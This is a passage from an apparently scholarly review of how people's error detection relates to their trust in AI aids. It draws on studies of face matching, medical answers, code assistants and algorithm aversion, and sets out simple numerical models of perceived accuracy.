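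This result is preliminary. People were grouped by their own answers rather than at random, so those who said no may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked. Carragher and colleagues had expected a roughly even split, but the distrustful group had only 30 people, which makes its average uncertain. Each of them had two wrong-advice trials, and together they answered about 40 of the 60 correctly. At the other group's rate, they would have answered about 32 correctly, a difference of about eight answers. A rough 95% interval for the difference of 0.27, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from 0.01 to 0.53.

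The comparison was also not among the researchers' seven preregistered hypotheses. They ran many exploratory tests, so a p-value of .044 is weak evidence. They tested the groups separately with and without advice, but did not report a test of the claim of interest, that the wrong advice lowered one group's score more than the other's.

Trusting the system was still the better policy overall. Participants' accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, and the median improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who did not. The trusting group lost slightly more on the two trials with wrong advice but gained more on the other 38. So, unlike in the tissue task, a person who accepted some wrong advice could still have good reason to rate the aid highly.

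Ratings given after the task were higher when these gains were larger. Carragher and colleagues also analysed earlier data from 101 people who did a similar task with a system that was 97.6% accurate. Afterwards, half said they would prefer the system to a human partner for a repeat of the task. The system's help had raised this group's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for the others. In a task like this, a high rating may reflect missed errors, real help from the aid, or, often, both.

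Some people trusted the system and still caught its errors. Fifteen of the 160 participants got all 40 aided pairs right, rejecting both wrong recommendations and accepting all 38 correct ones. Across the whole sample, participants who trusted the system more tended to be more accurate in the aided part (a rank correlation of .25). Those who matched or beat the system had also been better at matching faces on their own, averaging 85.7% correct against 79.2% for the rest. Skill may therefore let a person trust an aid without copying its mistakes.

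### Medical answers that readers cannot check

An answer about occipital neuralgia is harder for most people to check than a count of dark and light cells. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied how lay readers rate such medical answers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which NEJM AI published as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The low-accuracy group contained the answers for which most judgments were "maybe" or "no".

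In the second of three experiments, 96 people each read ten questions and an answer to each, without knowing who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid and rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

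If "not valid" counts as noticing an error, readers noticed one in 13% of the low-accuracy answers and gave a false alarm on 5% of the high-accuracy ones. Their ratings of validity and trustworthiness differed little between the two kinds of answer, and neither difference was statistically significant (p = .124 for validity and .156 for trustworthiness). All three ratings were slightly lower for the low-accuracy answers, however, so readers may have had a weak sense of the difference that the experiment was too small to confirm.

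This fits the idea that an error nobody notices doesn't lower an aid's ratings. It does not show that readers who noticed more errors gave lower ratings, because Shekar and colleagues compared ratings across kinds of answer rather than across readers. A researcher could in principle test this with the same data by correlating the number of low-accuracy answers each person judged valid with that person's trust in the accurate answers. Trust in the inaccurate answers would nearly repeat the validity question, since participants gave both judgments about the same text within a minute or so.

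The labels are also less definite than the title suggests. The physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that "is up for debate or is very dependent on the situation", so a lay reader who called such an answer valid had not necessarily missed a mistake. The physicians also knew that a machine had written the answers, which seems to have made them stricter. Six other physicians who didn't know the source rated GPT-3's answers and the doctors' about equally accurate, while physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's lower. Shekar and colleagues describe the low-accuracy advice as potentially harmful, but the physicians did not rate harm.

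The comparison with doctors is less informative, because doctors on such a forum tend to answer voluntarily and may not have tried to give their best or most thorough answers (Hedrih, 2025, *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*). GPT-3 is also an old model, so the 44% of its answers that fell into the low-accuracy group cannot be taken as the rate for a current chatbot. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings about readers to hold for newer models, because these still produce some false information. That is plausible, but if errors become rarer, readers will see correct answers more often, and high trust in the system as a whole will be easier to justify.

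### Insecure code

Programmers can run the code an assistant gives them, but running it often doesn't reveal a security flaw. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly university students, a series of short programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 could not. In one task, participants had to write a function that opens files only in a folder called "/safedir". The assistant typically suggested checking whether the file's path began with "/safedir". This code opens the right files, so it looks correct, but an attacker can reach files outside the folder by adding "..", which means "go up one folder", to the path.

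After the tasks, participants who had the assistant rated how much they trusted it to write secure code. On every task in the analysis, those whose solution was secure trusted it less than those whose solution was insecure. The secure group's average rating was 1.5 on the folder task, against 4.0 for the insecure group, and 1.0 against 3.53 on a task about signing messages.

These gaps are the widest in any of the studies, but they rest on very few people. Of the 33 participants with the assistant, only four (12%) solved the folder task securely. One (3%) solved the signing task securely, so the average of 1.0 is that one person's rating.

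A secure solution is also only an indirect measure of error detection. The participant may have spotted a flaw in the suggested code, written the code without the assistant's help, or used a safe method without thinking about security. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of secure solutions differed considerably from anything the assistant had suggested, so these participants had rarely just copied good advice. But prior knowledge could explain both the secure code and the low trust, since someone who knows the field may distrust such a tool before seeing any of its mistakes. On most tasks, participants with security experience copied fewer of the assistant's suggestions than those without it (9.2% compared with 22.4% for encryption, and 6.7% compared with 25.3% for a database task).

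Missed flaws also seem to have improved people's opinion of their own work. On every task, participants with the assistant believed, on average, that their solutions were more secure than participants without it did, although their solutions were less secure on four of the five tasks. The harm an assistant does varies between experiments. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a study by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs than people without one, and a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. These figures measure code quality, not trust, so they neither support nor weaken the relation that Perry and colleagues observed. They do show why that study's 2022 results are a poor guide to how often users of later assistants will encounter a flaw.

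### The tasks compared

The studies measured error detection in different ways and collected ratings at different times, so their effect sizes are not comparable. The table gives only the direction of each result.

| Task | Measure of error detection | Rating and when people gave it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying tissue samples (Vicente and Matute; Vicente and colleagues) | Wrong answers on samples with wrong labels | Helpfulness, accuracy and trust, after the task | More wrong advice accepted, higher ratings in six experiments; no relation in one |
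| Judging explanations of moral verdicts (Park and colleagues) | Saying that the reasoning contains an error | Trust in the system's future judgments, after the question about errors | Error flagged, lower trust |
| Matching faces (Carragher and colleagues) | Correct answers on two wrong-advice trials | Trust in the system, yes or no, before the aided part | Fewer errors corrected by those who trusted it; exploratory result |
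| Reading medical answers (Shekar and colleagues) | Saying that an answer is not valid | Trustworthiness of the same answer, immediately afterwards | No comparison between readers; inaccurate answers rated almost as high as accurate ones |
| Writing secure code (Perry and colleagues) | Secure final code, an indirect measure | Trust in the assistant to write secure code, after the tasks | Secure code, lower trust; very few secure solutions |

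## Why missed errors can raise ratings: a model with numbers

Missed errors may raise an aid's ratings, and trust may lead people to check less, but two other explanations are possible. A characteristic such as skill could affect both how many errors people catch and how they rate the aid. People may also rate advice well to justify having followed it. All four explanations would produce the pattern seen in most of the tasks above, so correlations alone cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when researchers reveal the errors, measure trust earlier or control what people do with the advice.

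| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Missed errors count as correct advice | If users learn the right answer after every case, those who accepted more wrong advice no longer rate the aid higher |
| Trust reduces checking | Trust measured before a case predicts acceptance of wrong advice on it, even if users learn of every error afterwards |
| Skill, attention or prior attitude affects both | The relation shrinks among people who are alike in these respects |
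| People justify what they have done | People rate advice higher if they chose to follow it than if someone told them to follow it |

The explanations are compatible, and several may apply to the same person.

### Missed errors count as correct advice

Suppose a user judges an aid's accuracy by counting the recommendations she believes were right. Let p be the aid's true accuracy, d the share of its errors that she catches, and f the share of its correct advice that she falsely rejects. The wrong recommendations she catches make up (1 − p)d of all cases, and the correct ones she mistakes for errors make up pf. She subtracts both:

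perceived accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)d − pf.

The aid in the tissue task was usually right on 50 of 60 samples. Among users who never reject correct advice (f = 0), one who catches all ten errors will estimate the aid's accuracy at 83.3%, the true figure. One who catches three errors will count 57 recommendations as correct and estimate 95%, and one who catches none will estimate 100%. Their estimates can span almost 17 percentage points even if all three users are equally good at arithmetic and have the same opinion of AI.

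Under the formula, a user's estimate can also be right by accident. With d = .5 and f = .1, the user's five missed errors and five false suspicions cancel out, so the estimate is again 83.3%.

According to the formula, the difference between catching every error and catching none is 1 − p. That is 16.7 points for this aid but five for an aid that is right 95% of the time, so missed errors should affect ratings less as aids improve. The third experiment of 2023 fits this explanation poorly. Its aid was wrong on a quarter of the samples, so the difference could be as large as 25 points, yet the correlation between accepted errors and perceived accuracy was only .055.

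False rejections can reverse the relation. An aid that is right five times out of six gives five correct recommendations for every error, so users have more chances to reject good advice than to catch mistakes. Someone who catches all the errors and rejects no correct advice perceives an accuracy of 83.3%. Someone who catches half the errors but rejects 20% of the correct advice perceives 75%, so the worse detector has the lower opinion of the aid. In general, the better detector gives the higher estimate when p times the difference in false rejection rates is greater than (1 − p) times the difference in error detection rates. This could not happen in the tissue task, where participants almost never rejected a correct label. It is more likely in a hard task, where weak users often disagree with good advice.

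*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) derives a special case. A judge chooses between two options, hears an advisor, and assumes that the advisor is right whenever they agree. If the judge's accuracy is a, the advisor's is b, and their mistakes are independent, the judge will estimate the advisor's accuracy at ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This is the formula above with p = b, d = a and f = 1 − a. If the advisor is right 80% of the time, a judge who is right 90% of the time will estimate the advisor's accuracy at 74%, and a judge who is right 70% of the time will estimate it at 62%. Both judges underrate the advisor, and the less accurate judge does so more.

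The result changes if the judge and the advisor tend to make the same mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this with 46 people who saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and said which held more. Participants then heard one of four recorded advisors and gave a final answer. The researchers set each advisor's accuracy at about 80% or 60% and, separately, its rate of agreement with the participant at about 80% or 60%. The advisor with low accuracy and high agreement therefore had to endorse most of the participant's errors. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others received no feedback on individual trials, and their trust ratings rose with agreement but not with accuracy. The formula predicts this, since judges don't catch the errors they share with the advisor.

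Simple counting misses two details of that experiment. Participants with feedback trusted accurate advisors more, but they also gave some credit for agreement, even though they could tell when the agreed answer was wrong. Participants without feedback let accurate advisors influence their answers slightly more, despite not rating them as more trustworthy. Pescetelli and Yeung attribute the second result to confidence. A judge who is 80% sure of her answer can infer that a disagreeing advisor still has a 20% chance of being right, while a judge who is certain can dismiss the advice. Error detection therefore comes in degrees, which the single number d does not capture. The advisors in this study had human faces and voices, but Lu and Yin have also examined agreement as a cue when the advisor is a machine-learning model.

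In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show how users of a language model respond when they learn which advice was wrong. Students held five short text conversations with the model about questions in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. In the first four, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Afterwards the students rated, from 1 to 7, how often it had said incorrect things.

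| The model's record in the first four conversations | Rating of how often it was wrong, with feedback | The same rating, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Right half of the time | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, students noticed problems with the unreliable models but rated one that was always wrong no worse than one that was right half the time. The groups with and without feedback took part at different times, but in a later experiment that assigned feedback at random, again only students who received it rated accurate models as less often incorrect. These results compare models rather than people, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much of the difference between individual users it explains.

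*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) reports high trust and satisfaction among novices learning to make charts with ChatGPT, although their charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. They tended to react only after something appeared to have gone wrong. This is consistent with missed errors raising ratings, but the evidence is weaker because there is no comparison with people who spotted the flaws.

The formula predicts the direction of ratings better than their level. If the uninformed participants in the first experiment in Vicente and Matute (2026) had recognised all the wrong advice they didn't accept, and suspected no other advice, they would have estimated an error rate of about 12%. They estimated 22.3%, nearly twice as high, so they evidently did not just count the errors they caught. Caught errors may stand out in memory, or people may adjust their estimates towards the error rate they had expected.

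### Trust and checking can reinforce each other

Some users may catch fewer errors than others because they trust the aid more and so check it less. Suppose that checking a case reveals an error 90% of the time and that users pick the cases they check at random. Someone who checks 20% of the 60 samples will on average catch 1.8 of the ten errors and perceive an accuracy of 97%. Someone who checks 80% will on average catch 7.2 errors and perceive an accuracy of 88%. If the first user checked little because she already trusted the aid, her estimate will seem to confirm that her trust was justified.

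This creates a feedback loop in which trust reduces checking, and less checking leaves more errors unseen, which makes the AI's record look better and increases trust. An invented rule shows how fast this could happen. A user checks 80% of a first batch of 60 samples. In each later batch, she checks a share equal to five times the error rate she perceived in the previous batch.

| Batch | Share of cases checked | Errors caught out of ten | Perceived accuracy |
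|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7.2 | 88% |
| 2 | 60% | 5.4 | 91% |
| 3 | 45% | 4.1 | 93% |
| 4 | 34% | 3.0 | 95% |

The aid's real accuracy stays at 83.3% throughout. The loop can also run in the other direction. Suppose a more cautious user checks a share of each batch equal to eight times the perceived error rate, and starts by checking 20%. This user will check 24% of the second batch and 29% of the third. With a multiplier of about 6.7, the share checked stays constant. Small differences in habits could therefore lead some users to check almost everything and others almost nothing.

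Participants accepted more wrong labels as the tissue task went on, which fits this loop. The same rise appeared in the third experiment of 2023 among people who had the aid first. Vicente and Matute name growing trust as one possible cause, but they did not ask participants about trust during the task, so the rise alone can't show whether trust caused it.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured users' trust after every case. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, with 30 cases per person. In each case, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The higher their rating, the more likely users were to switch to the AI's answer on the next case where it differed from their own. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust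 was high and 8% when it was lower.

Users learned about each error straight away, so unnoticed errors can't explain this result. It is the best evidence here that trust comes before acceptance of wrong advice. But the analysis pooled cases from all users, so it doesn't show whether people accepted more wrong advice when their trust was higher or whether more trusting people accepted more of it. For example, a doctor who is unsure of her own diagnoses might report high trust and defer to the AI throughout. Only 20 doctors took part, and the AI gave a wrong diagnosis that contradicted the doctor's own in a small share of their cases. In the science task, making users wait ten seconds whenever their trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance, which suggests that highly trusting users had been deciding too quickly.

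*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged whether details that an AI had extracted from science articles were correct. About 30% were wrong. The researchers randomly gave participants the full article, three relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of why the detail was right. People with the explanations accepted more details as correct, caught fewer errors and trusted the AI more. The explanations may have set off the loop by making it seem unnecessary to check the article. They may also have raised trust directly by sounding convincing, in which case trust and missed errors had a common cause.

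The loop depends on users accepting the AI's answers less often when they check them, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with the AI on 50% of the trials where they consulted evidence and on 64% of the others. But they chose when to consult it and may have done so mainly when they already had doubts.

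How often people check in practice is uncertain. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an industry survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, so a user who checks 20% of cases is plausible. But Pyae's *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it.

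Pyae's survey also contains the clearest evidence against the loop. The correlation between trust in a chatbot's answers and double-checking was .01, with a 95% interval from −.15 to .17. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. A strong negative relation is therefore unlikely in this group, but a weak one is possible. Each measure was a single question about people's general habits, and people who say they double-check may not actually do it.

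Whether people check an aid's output also depends on how much effort checking takes, whatever they think of the aid. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research in which people relied on an AI more when its output took more effort to check. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried a system for reviewing scientific literature said they would accept its summaries without further checks. Participants who expected the system to save them time were somewhat more likely to say this (rank correlation of .30). A user who values saved time has a reason both to skip the checks and to call the aid helpful, even if she doesn't think it especially accurate.

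### Skill, attention and prior attitude

People who know a subject well may catch more errors and also expect less of a machine. The programmers who wrote secure code and distrusted their assistant may have been such people. Readers who know little may do the opposite. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check articles that contain data, found that participants with lower data literacy were far more willing to leave the checking to an AI tool than to verify claims themselves. The study was small and identifies only a few such participants.

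In the tissue task, differences in attention are a more plausible cause than differences in skill, but inattention alone doesn't lead to a high rating. A participant who wants to finish quickly could just as well tick the middle of every scale. If inattentive participants give high ratings because they saw nothing wrong, the explanation is again that they count missed errors as correct advice.

Attitude can affect ratings more directly. Someone who already believes that computers are objective may follow the labels and later repeat that belief on the questionnaire, whatever happened in between. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) attributes the difference in how people used human and AI advice largely to their prior beliefs. Need for cognition, a taste for thinking things through, may matter too. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, people who scored high on a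 questionnaire about this trait were best able to resist the advisor's persuasion. That is not quite the same as detecting errors, because the advisors they resisted were sometimes right.

The size of the correlations limits how much a single common cause can explain. When two measures are related only because both depend on a third factor, their correlation is the product of their correlations with that factor. To produce a correlation of .45, which is typical of helpfulness ratings in the 2026 tissue experiments, a factor equally related to both measures would have to correlate with each at about .67. It would then share 45% of its variation with a count of accepted errors and 45% with the answer to a single rating question. Few personality traits or general attitudes are likely to be related that closely to both. Several weaker causes could together produce the same correlation, or a prior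 attitude could combine with the loop and grow stronger during the task.

### Justifying advice already followed

A person who has copied an aid's answer 50 times may not want to think she was foolish to do so. Rating the aid as accurate makes her conduct look sensible. Unlike the other explanations, this one doesn't require her to have missed any errors. She could notice an error, follow the advice anyway, and then rate the aid highly.

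There is very little evidence for it. Jones and colleagues mention something similar when they discuss the students who received no feedback. When a model disagreed with a student in the first four conversations, the one that was always right persuaded the student 83% of the time, and the one that was always wrong did so 53% of the time. Students later rated the accurate model as wrong less often. The researchers suggest that having relied on a model may have influenced how students judged it, but they did not test this, and students may instead have found the correct arguments more convincing.

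The groups with feedback show that any such effect has limits. The model that was always wrong in the first four conversations still persuaded 61% of its group in the fifth. These students rated their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the accurate model. Following bad advice did not lead them to defend it once they knew it was bad. To test the explanation properly, researchers could instruct half of the users to enter the aid's answer in every case and let the other half decide for themselves. They could then compare ratings between users from each half who had entered the same wrong answers and noticed the same number of errors.

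### When trust rises after users catch errors

Most users expect a certain accuracy from an aid before they begin, so a user can catch every error and still end up trusting the aid more. A simple model treats this expectation as earlier experience. If a user expects an accuracy of .50, and that expectation carries as much weight as 20 cases, she starts as though she had seen ten correct and ten wrong recommendations. She then works through 60 cases and adds what she sees to those counts.

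If she catches all ten errors, she adds 50 correct recommendations, and her estimate becomes (10 + 50) / 80 = .75. If she misses all ten, it becomes (10 + 60) / 80 = .875. A user who expects an accuracy of .95 starts with 19 correct recommendations out of 20.

| Expected accuracy | Estimate after catching all ten errors | Estimate after missing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .75 | .875 |
| .95 | .8625 | .9875 |

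In this model, a user's estimate rises whenever the accuracy she perceives during the task is higher than she expected. An aid that is right 50 times out of 60 is better than the sceptical user expected, so she becomes more trusting even after catching ten errors, while the optimistic user who catches the same ten becomes less trusting. But in each row, the user who catches the errors ends up .125 below the one who misses them. A study in which average trust rises over time therefore doesn't refute the idea that good detectors trust an aid less than poor ones.

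Prior expectations can hide this difference if good detectors are also more optimistic. An optimist who catches every error ends at .8625, just below a sceptic who misses every error (.875). If both expectations count as much as 40 cases instead of 20, the optimist ends at .88 and the sceptic at .80, so the better detector trusts the aid more. If good detectors instead start out sceptical, the usual relation between detection and trust is stronger than missed errors alone would make it.

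For chatbots, the optimistic row seems closer to reality. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the language model was already high in the first conversation and fell mainly when feedback showed that the model was wrong. In their last experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisors. Trust still had some room to grow, since a record of correct answers raised the model's success rate from 74% to 90% in an exploratory comparison that allowed for how often the advice was true.

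The model assumes that users give every case the same weight and keep using the aid, but some do neither. One participant in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* stopped using the automatic checker for the rest of the session after it gave an incorrect verdict at the start. If this person had begun with an expectation of .95, one error would have lowered it to .90 if it carried the weight of 20 cases, and to .63 if it carried the weight of two. The checker was right in 44 of 45 cases that the researchers assessed, but someone who has stopped using a tool can't find that out, so early distrust can sustain itself just as early trust can.

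### Helpfulness can follow a different rule

If a task has two possible answers and a user who rejects the aid's advice gives the other one, her accuracy with the aid is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d. Catching errors raises her accuracy but lowers the aid's perceived accuracy. The aid's benefit is her accuracy with it minus the accuracy she would have had alone.

The table shows three invented users of an aid that is right 85% of the time. None of them rejects correct advice.

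| Accuracy alone | Share of the aid's errors caught | Accuracy with the aid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 85% | 15 points |
| 70% | Two thirds | 95% | 25 points |
| 98% | All | 100% | 2 points |

The expert in the last row catches every error but gains almost nothing from the aid, so she may be right to call it unhelpful. The user in the first row gains 15 points despite catching no errors, so she can reasonably rate it higher. The user who misses errors would then rate the aid as more helpful, though neither has misjudged it. The first two users are equally able on their own, and the one who catches more errors benefits more. If studies compared only people of equal ability on a difficult task, those who catch more errors might find the aid more helpful.

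For that to happen, the second user has to recognise correct answers that she wouldn't have found herself. If she could judge advice only by comparing it with her own answer, she would reject good advice every time she was mistaken and finish at 70%. Recognising such answers is realistic for some tasks, such as following a proof or running suggested code, and less so for judging whether two faces match.

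Users also need to know how well they have done. Without feedback, the user who missed all 15 errors in 100 cases and the one who caught ten and missed five both believe that all their final answers were right. Neither can see that the second gained more, and the second remembers the ten corrections she had to make, so she may still give the lower rating. She could see her advantage if she got feedback or if wrong answers soon caused visible trouble.

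A chatbot user who catches an error can ask for a better answer, so the error may lower the rating less. Among the chatbot users Pyae surveyed, those who felt more comfortable telling the chatbot it was wrong were also more satisfied with it (a correlation of .38). They also trusted it slightly more (.22), but that relation was no longer significant when Pyae correlated ranks. Pyae asked how comfortable users were with correcting a chatbot, so we can't tell from the answers whether these users caught more errors than the others.

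## Experiments that control which errors users see

To test whether noticing an error lowers trust, researchers can control which errors people see and then point them out. In most of these experiments, trust or willingness to use the aid falls. The fall is sometimes small, and it depends on how serious the error seems and what people think caused it.

### Watching an algorithm before choosing it

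The best-known evidence is the five studies in *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the forecasts they chose. Before choosing, some watched the algorithm make forecasts, some watched the human, some watched both and some neither. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

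The studies randomly assigned participants to watch the algorithm or not, so differences in skill or prior trust can't explain the result. But those who watched saw good forecasts as well as bad ones, and the good ones evidently didn't make up for the bad. This makes sense if they had expected near-perfection, like the optimistic user in the belief-updating example above. The studies also measured which of two forecasters participants chose. Someone may think an algorithm is fairly accurate and still prefer a person, so a different choice doesn't show how far trust fell. It does show that people who notice errors can become too distrustful, since the human they preferred was the worse forecaster.

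Users' trust also depends on why they think an aid made an error. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions of it, unless they had learned why it might err. For example, a user who knows that an aid detects human-like shapes can attribute a false alarm to a shadow that resembles a person.

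This explanation made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when this wasn't warranted. Explaining errors in general terms has this weakness because users learn that mistakes have an understandable cause, but not how many there are or which recommendations are wrong.

*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) reports three studies in which people reacted more favourably to an error when the system was described as "AI" than when it was described as "algorithmic". Candrian and Scherer explain the difference using attribution theory, which deals with how people decide what caused an event. In their account, people expect a program with fixed rules to repeat its mistake but think a system that learns may do better next time. If so, experiments with "algorithms" may overstate how harshly people judge a current chatbot. The label is a poor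 reason for leniency, however, because a system called AI doesn't necessarily learn from the error a user has just seen.

### Bids for a tool that fails once, three times or five times

Most of the early experiments used systems that chose between fixed options or predicted a number. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data from 577 adults in the United States.

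Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. They predicted whether the tool would succeed before seeing each result, and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. At the end they saw a summary that included the percentage of errors. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. With so much feedback, an attentive participant could hardly have missed an error.

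Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each of which earned 50 cents if successful. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, while those who bid less paid nothing and didn't use it.

This procedure gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them. Someone who thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should value the attempt at 30 cents, if she cares only about the average payoff. If she bids 40 cents and the price is 35, she pays more than the attempt is worth, and if she bids 20 and the price is 25, she misses a chance to buy it for less than it is worth.

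The table gives the average bids. The last two columns are calculations that assume people cared only about the average payoff.

| Errors in ten attempts | Mean bid | Chance of success implied by the bid | Bid justified by the success rate they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

Seeing more errors therefore caused people to offer less for the tool, and the drop in bids from each group to the next was statistically significant. But the effect was small. The success rate that participants saw fell by 40 percentage points from the first group to the last, while the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12 points. All three groups also bid less than the tool's record justified, especially the group that saw the best record.

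Some of this caution was reasonable. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so a failure could have been their own fault. Writing also takes effort, and some people dislike gambling even when the bet is favorable.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of noticing errors from the effect of using a worse tool. People who saw five failures had watched a tool that failed half the time, so they were right to offer less for it. Separating the two effects would require giving everyone the same tool with the same errors and revealing the errors to only half the participants. The experiment by Jones and colleagues that assigned feedback at random comes closest.

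Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. They cite earlier studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had failed at something described as easy. People might infer from a failure on an easy task that the system can't be trusted with anything harder.

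The bids hardly differed, at 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones (p = .16). A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 3 cents, so the difference could still be as large as the effect of two additional errors, which lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents.

Two other results suggest that difficulty may matter somewhat. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the task. Failures on easy diagrams had a slightly worse effect on these ratings than failures on hard ones, by 0.09 points. The published p-value of .036 comes from a one-sided test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones, while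 other participants showed no such difference. People who know little about AI may assume that tasks they find easy are also easy for AI.

### Serious errors and late errors

One error can affect users' trust more than another even if the aid's accuracy stays the same. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people review 14 images classified by a simulated AI. Half of the scenarios concerned military security, and the other half concerned social media posts that might harm children. Participants said whether they agreed with each classification and then saw the correct answer.

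Most groups saw one error, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. The error was serious or minor, as judged by people in an earlier test, and it came first, last or at a random point. Other groups saw no error. At the end, everyone rated 12 statements about trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Condition | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error at random point | No error |
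|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor error | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

The two "no error" groups should have had the same experience, but their ratings differ by 0.14 points, which gives an idea of how much chance alone can move these averages. Compared with the two groups' combined average of 3.33, minor errors lowered trust by less than 0.1 points, wherever they occurred. Serious errors lowered it by about 0.3 points when they occurred at the start or at a random point, and by 0.6 points when they occurred at the end.

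Noticing an error is therefore not enough to lower trust much. One participant complained that the device "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This is a reasonable way to judge an aid, since the harm it can do depends on how serious its errors are as well as how often it makes them. It also means that errors don't affect trust only by lowering perceived accuracy, since a minor error and a serious one would lower it equally.

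Two features of the design may have exaggerated the contrast. The sample feedback in the appendix described the mistake as "a very minor misclassification", so participants didn't have to judge its severity themselves. Also, three of the 12 statements concerned risk, including "It is risky to interact with" the device, so a serious error could lower the score on those statements without making participants think the device was less competent.

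Freel and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that late, serious errors damage trust mainly in the military setting. They based it on the lack of significant comparisons in the social media setting. In that setting, people who saw a serious final error rated their trust 0.55 points lower than people in the matching group without an error. The published p-value of .34 includes a correction for multiple comparisons, and the published figures are consistent with correcting for all 120 pairs of the 16 groups. Without the correction, the p-value would be about .003. A direct test of whether the combined effect of severity and timing differed between the settings found no significant difference (p = .58).

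The effect of timing is also less certain than the effect of severity. When the researchers left out the groups without errors, timing was barely significant (p = .047), and the evidence that it mattered more for serious errors was weaker (p = .08). People who saw the error last rated the device almost immediately afterwards, while the others had seen up to 13 correct classifications since the error. The difference might fade if participants rated the device a day later.

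Studies of robots also differ on when errors reduce trust most. Freel and colleagues cite one in which trust fell most when the robot failed at the end of a task, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which serious errors reduced trust more when they came at the start.

### Errors that users must find for themselves

In all the experiments for which this section has given numbers so far, participants learned which answers were wrong. Outside the laboratory, users often have to find out for themselves, and the effect of an error then depends on whether they can recognise it.

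In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) had experts and novices in a subject review the output of an image classifier that explained its answers. The classifier was equally accurate for everyone, but some participants saw its errors early and others late. Experts who saw errors early formed a bad first impression and trusted the system less for the rest of the session. Experts who saw errors late adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the system too much because they lacked the knowledge to detect its errors.

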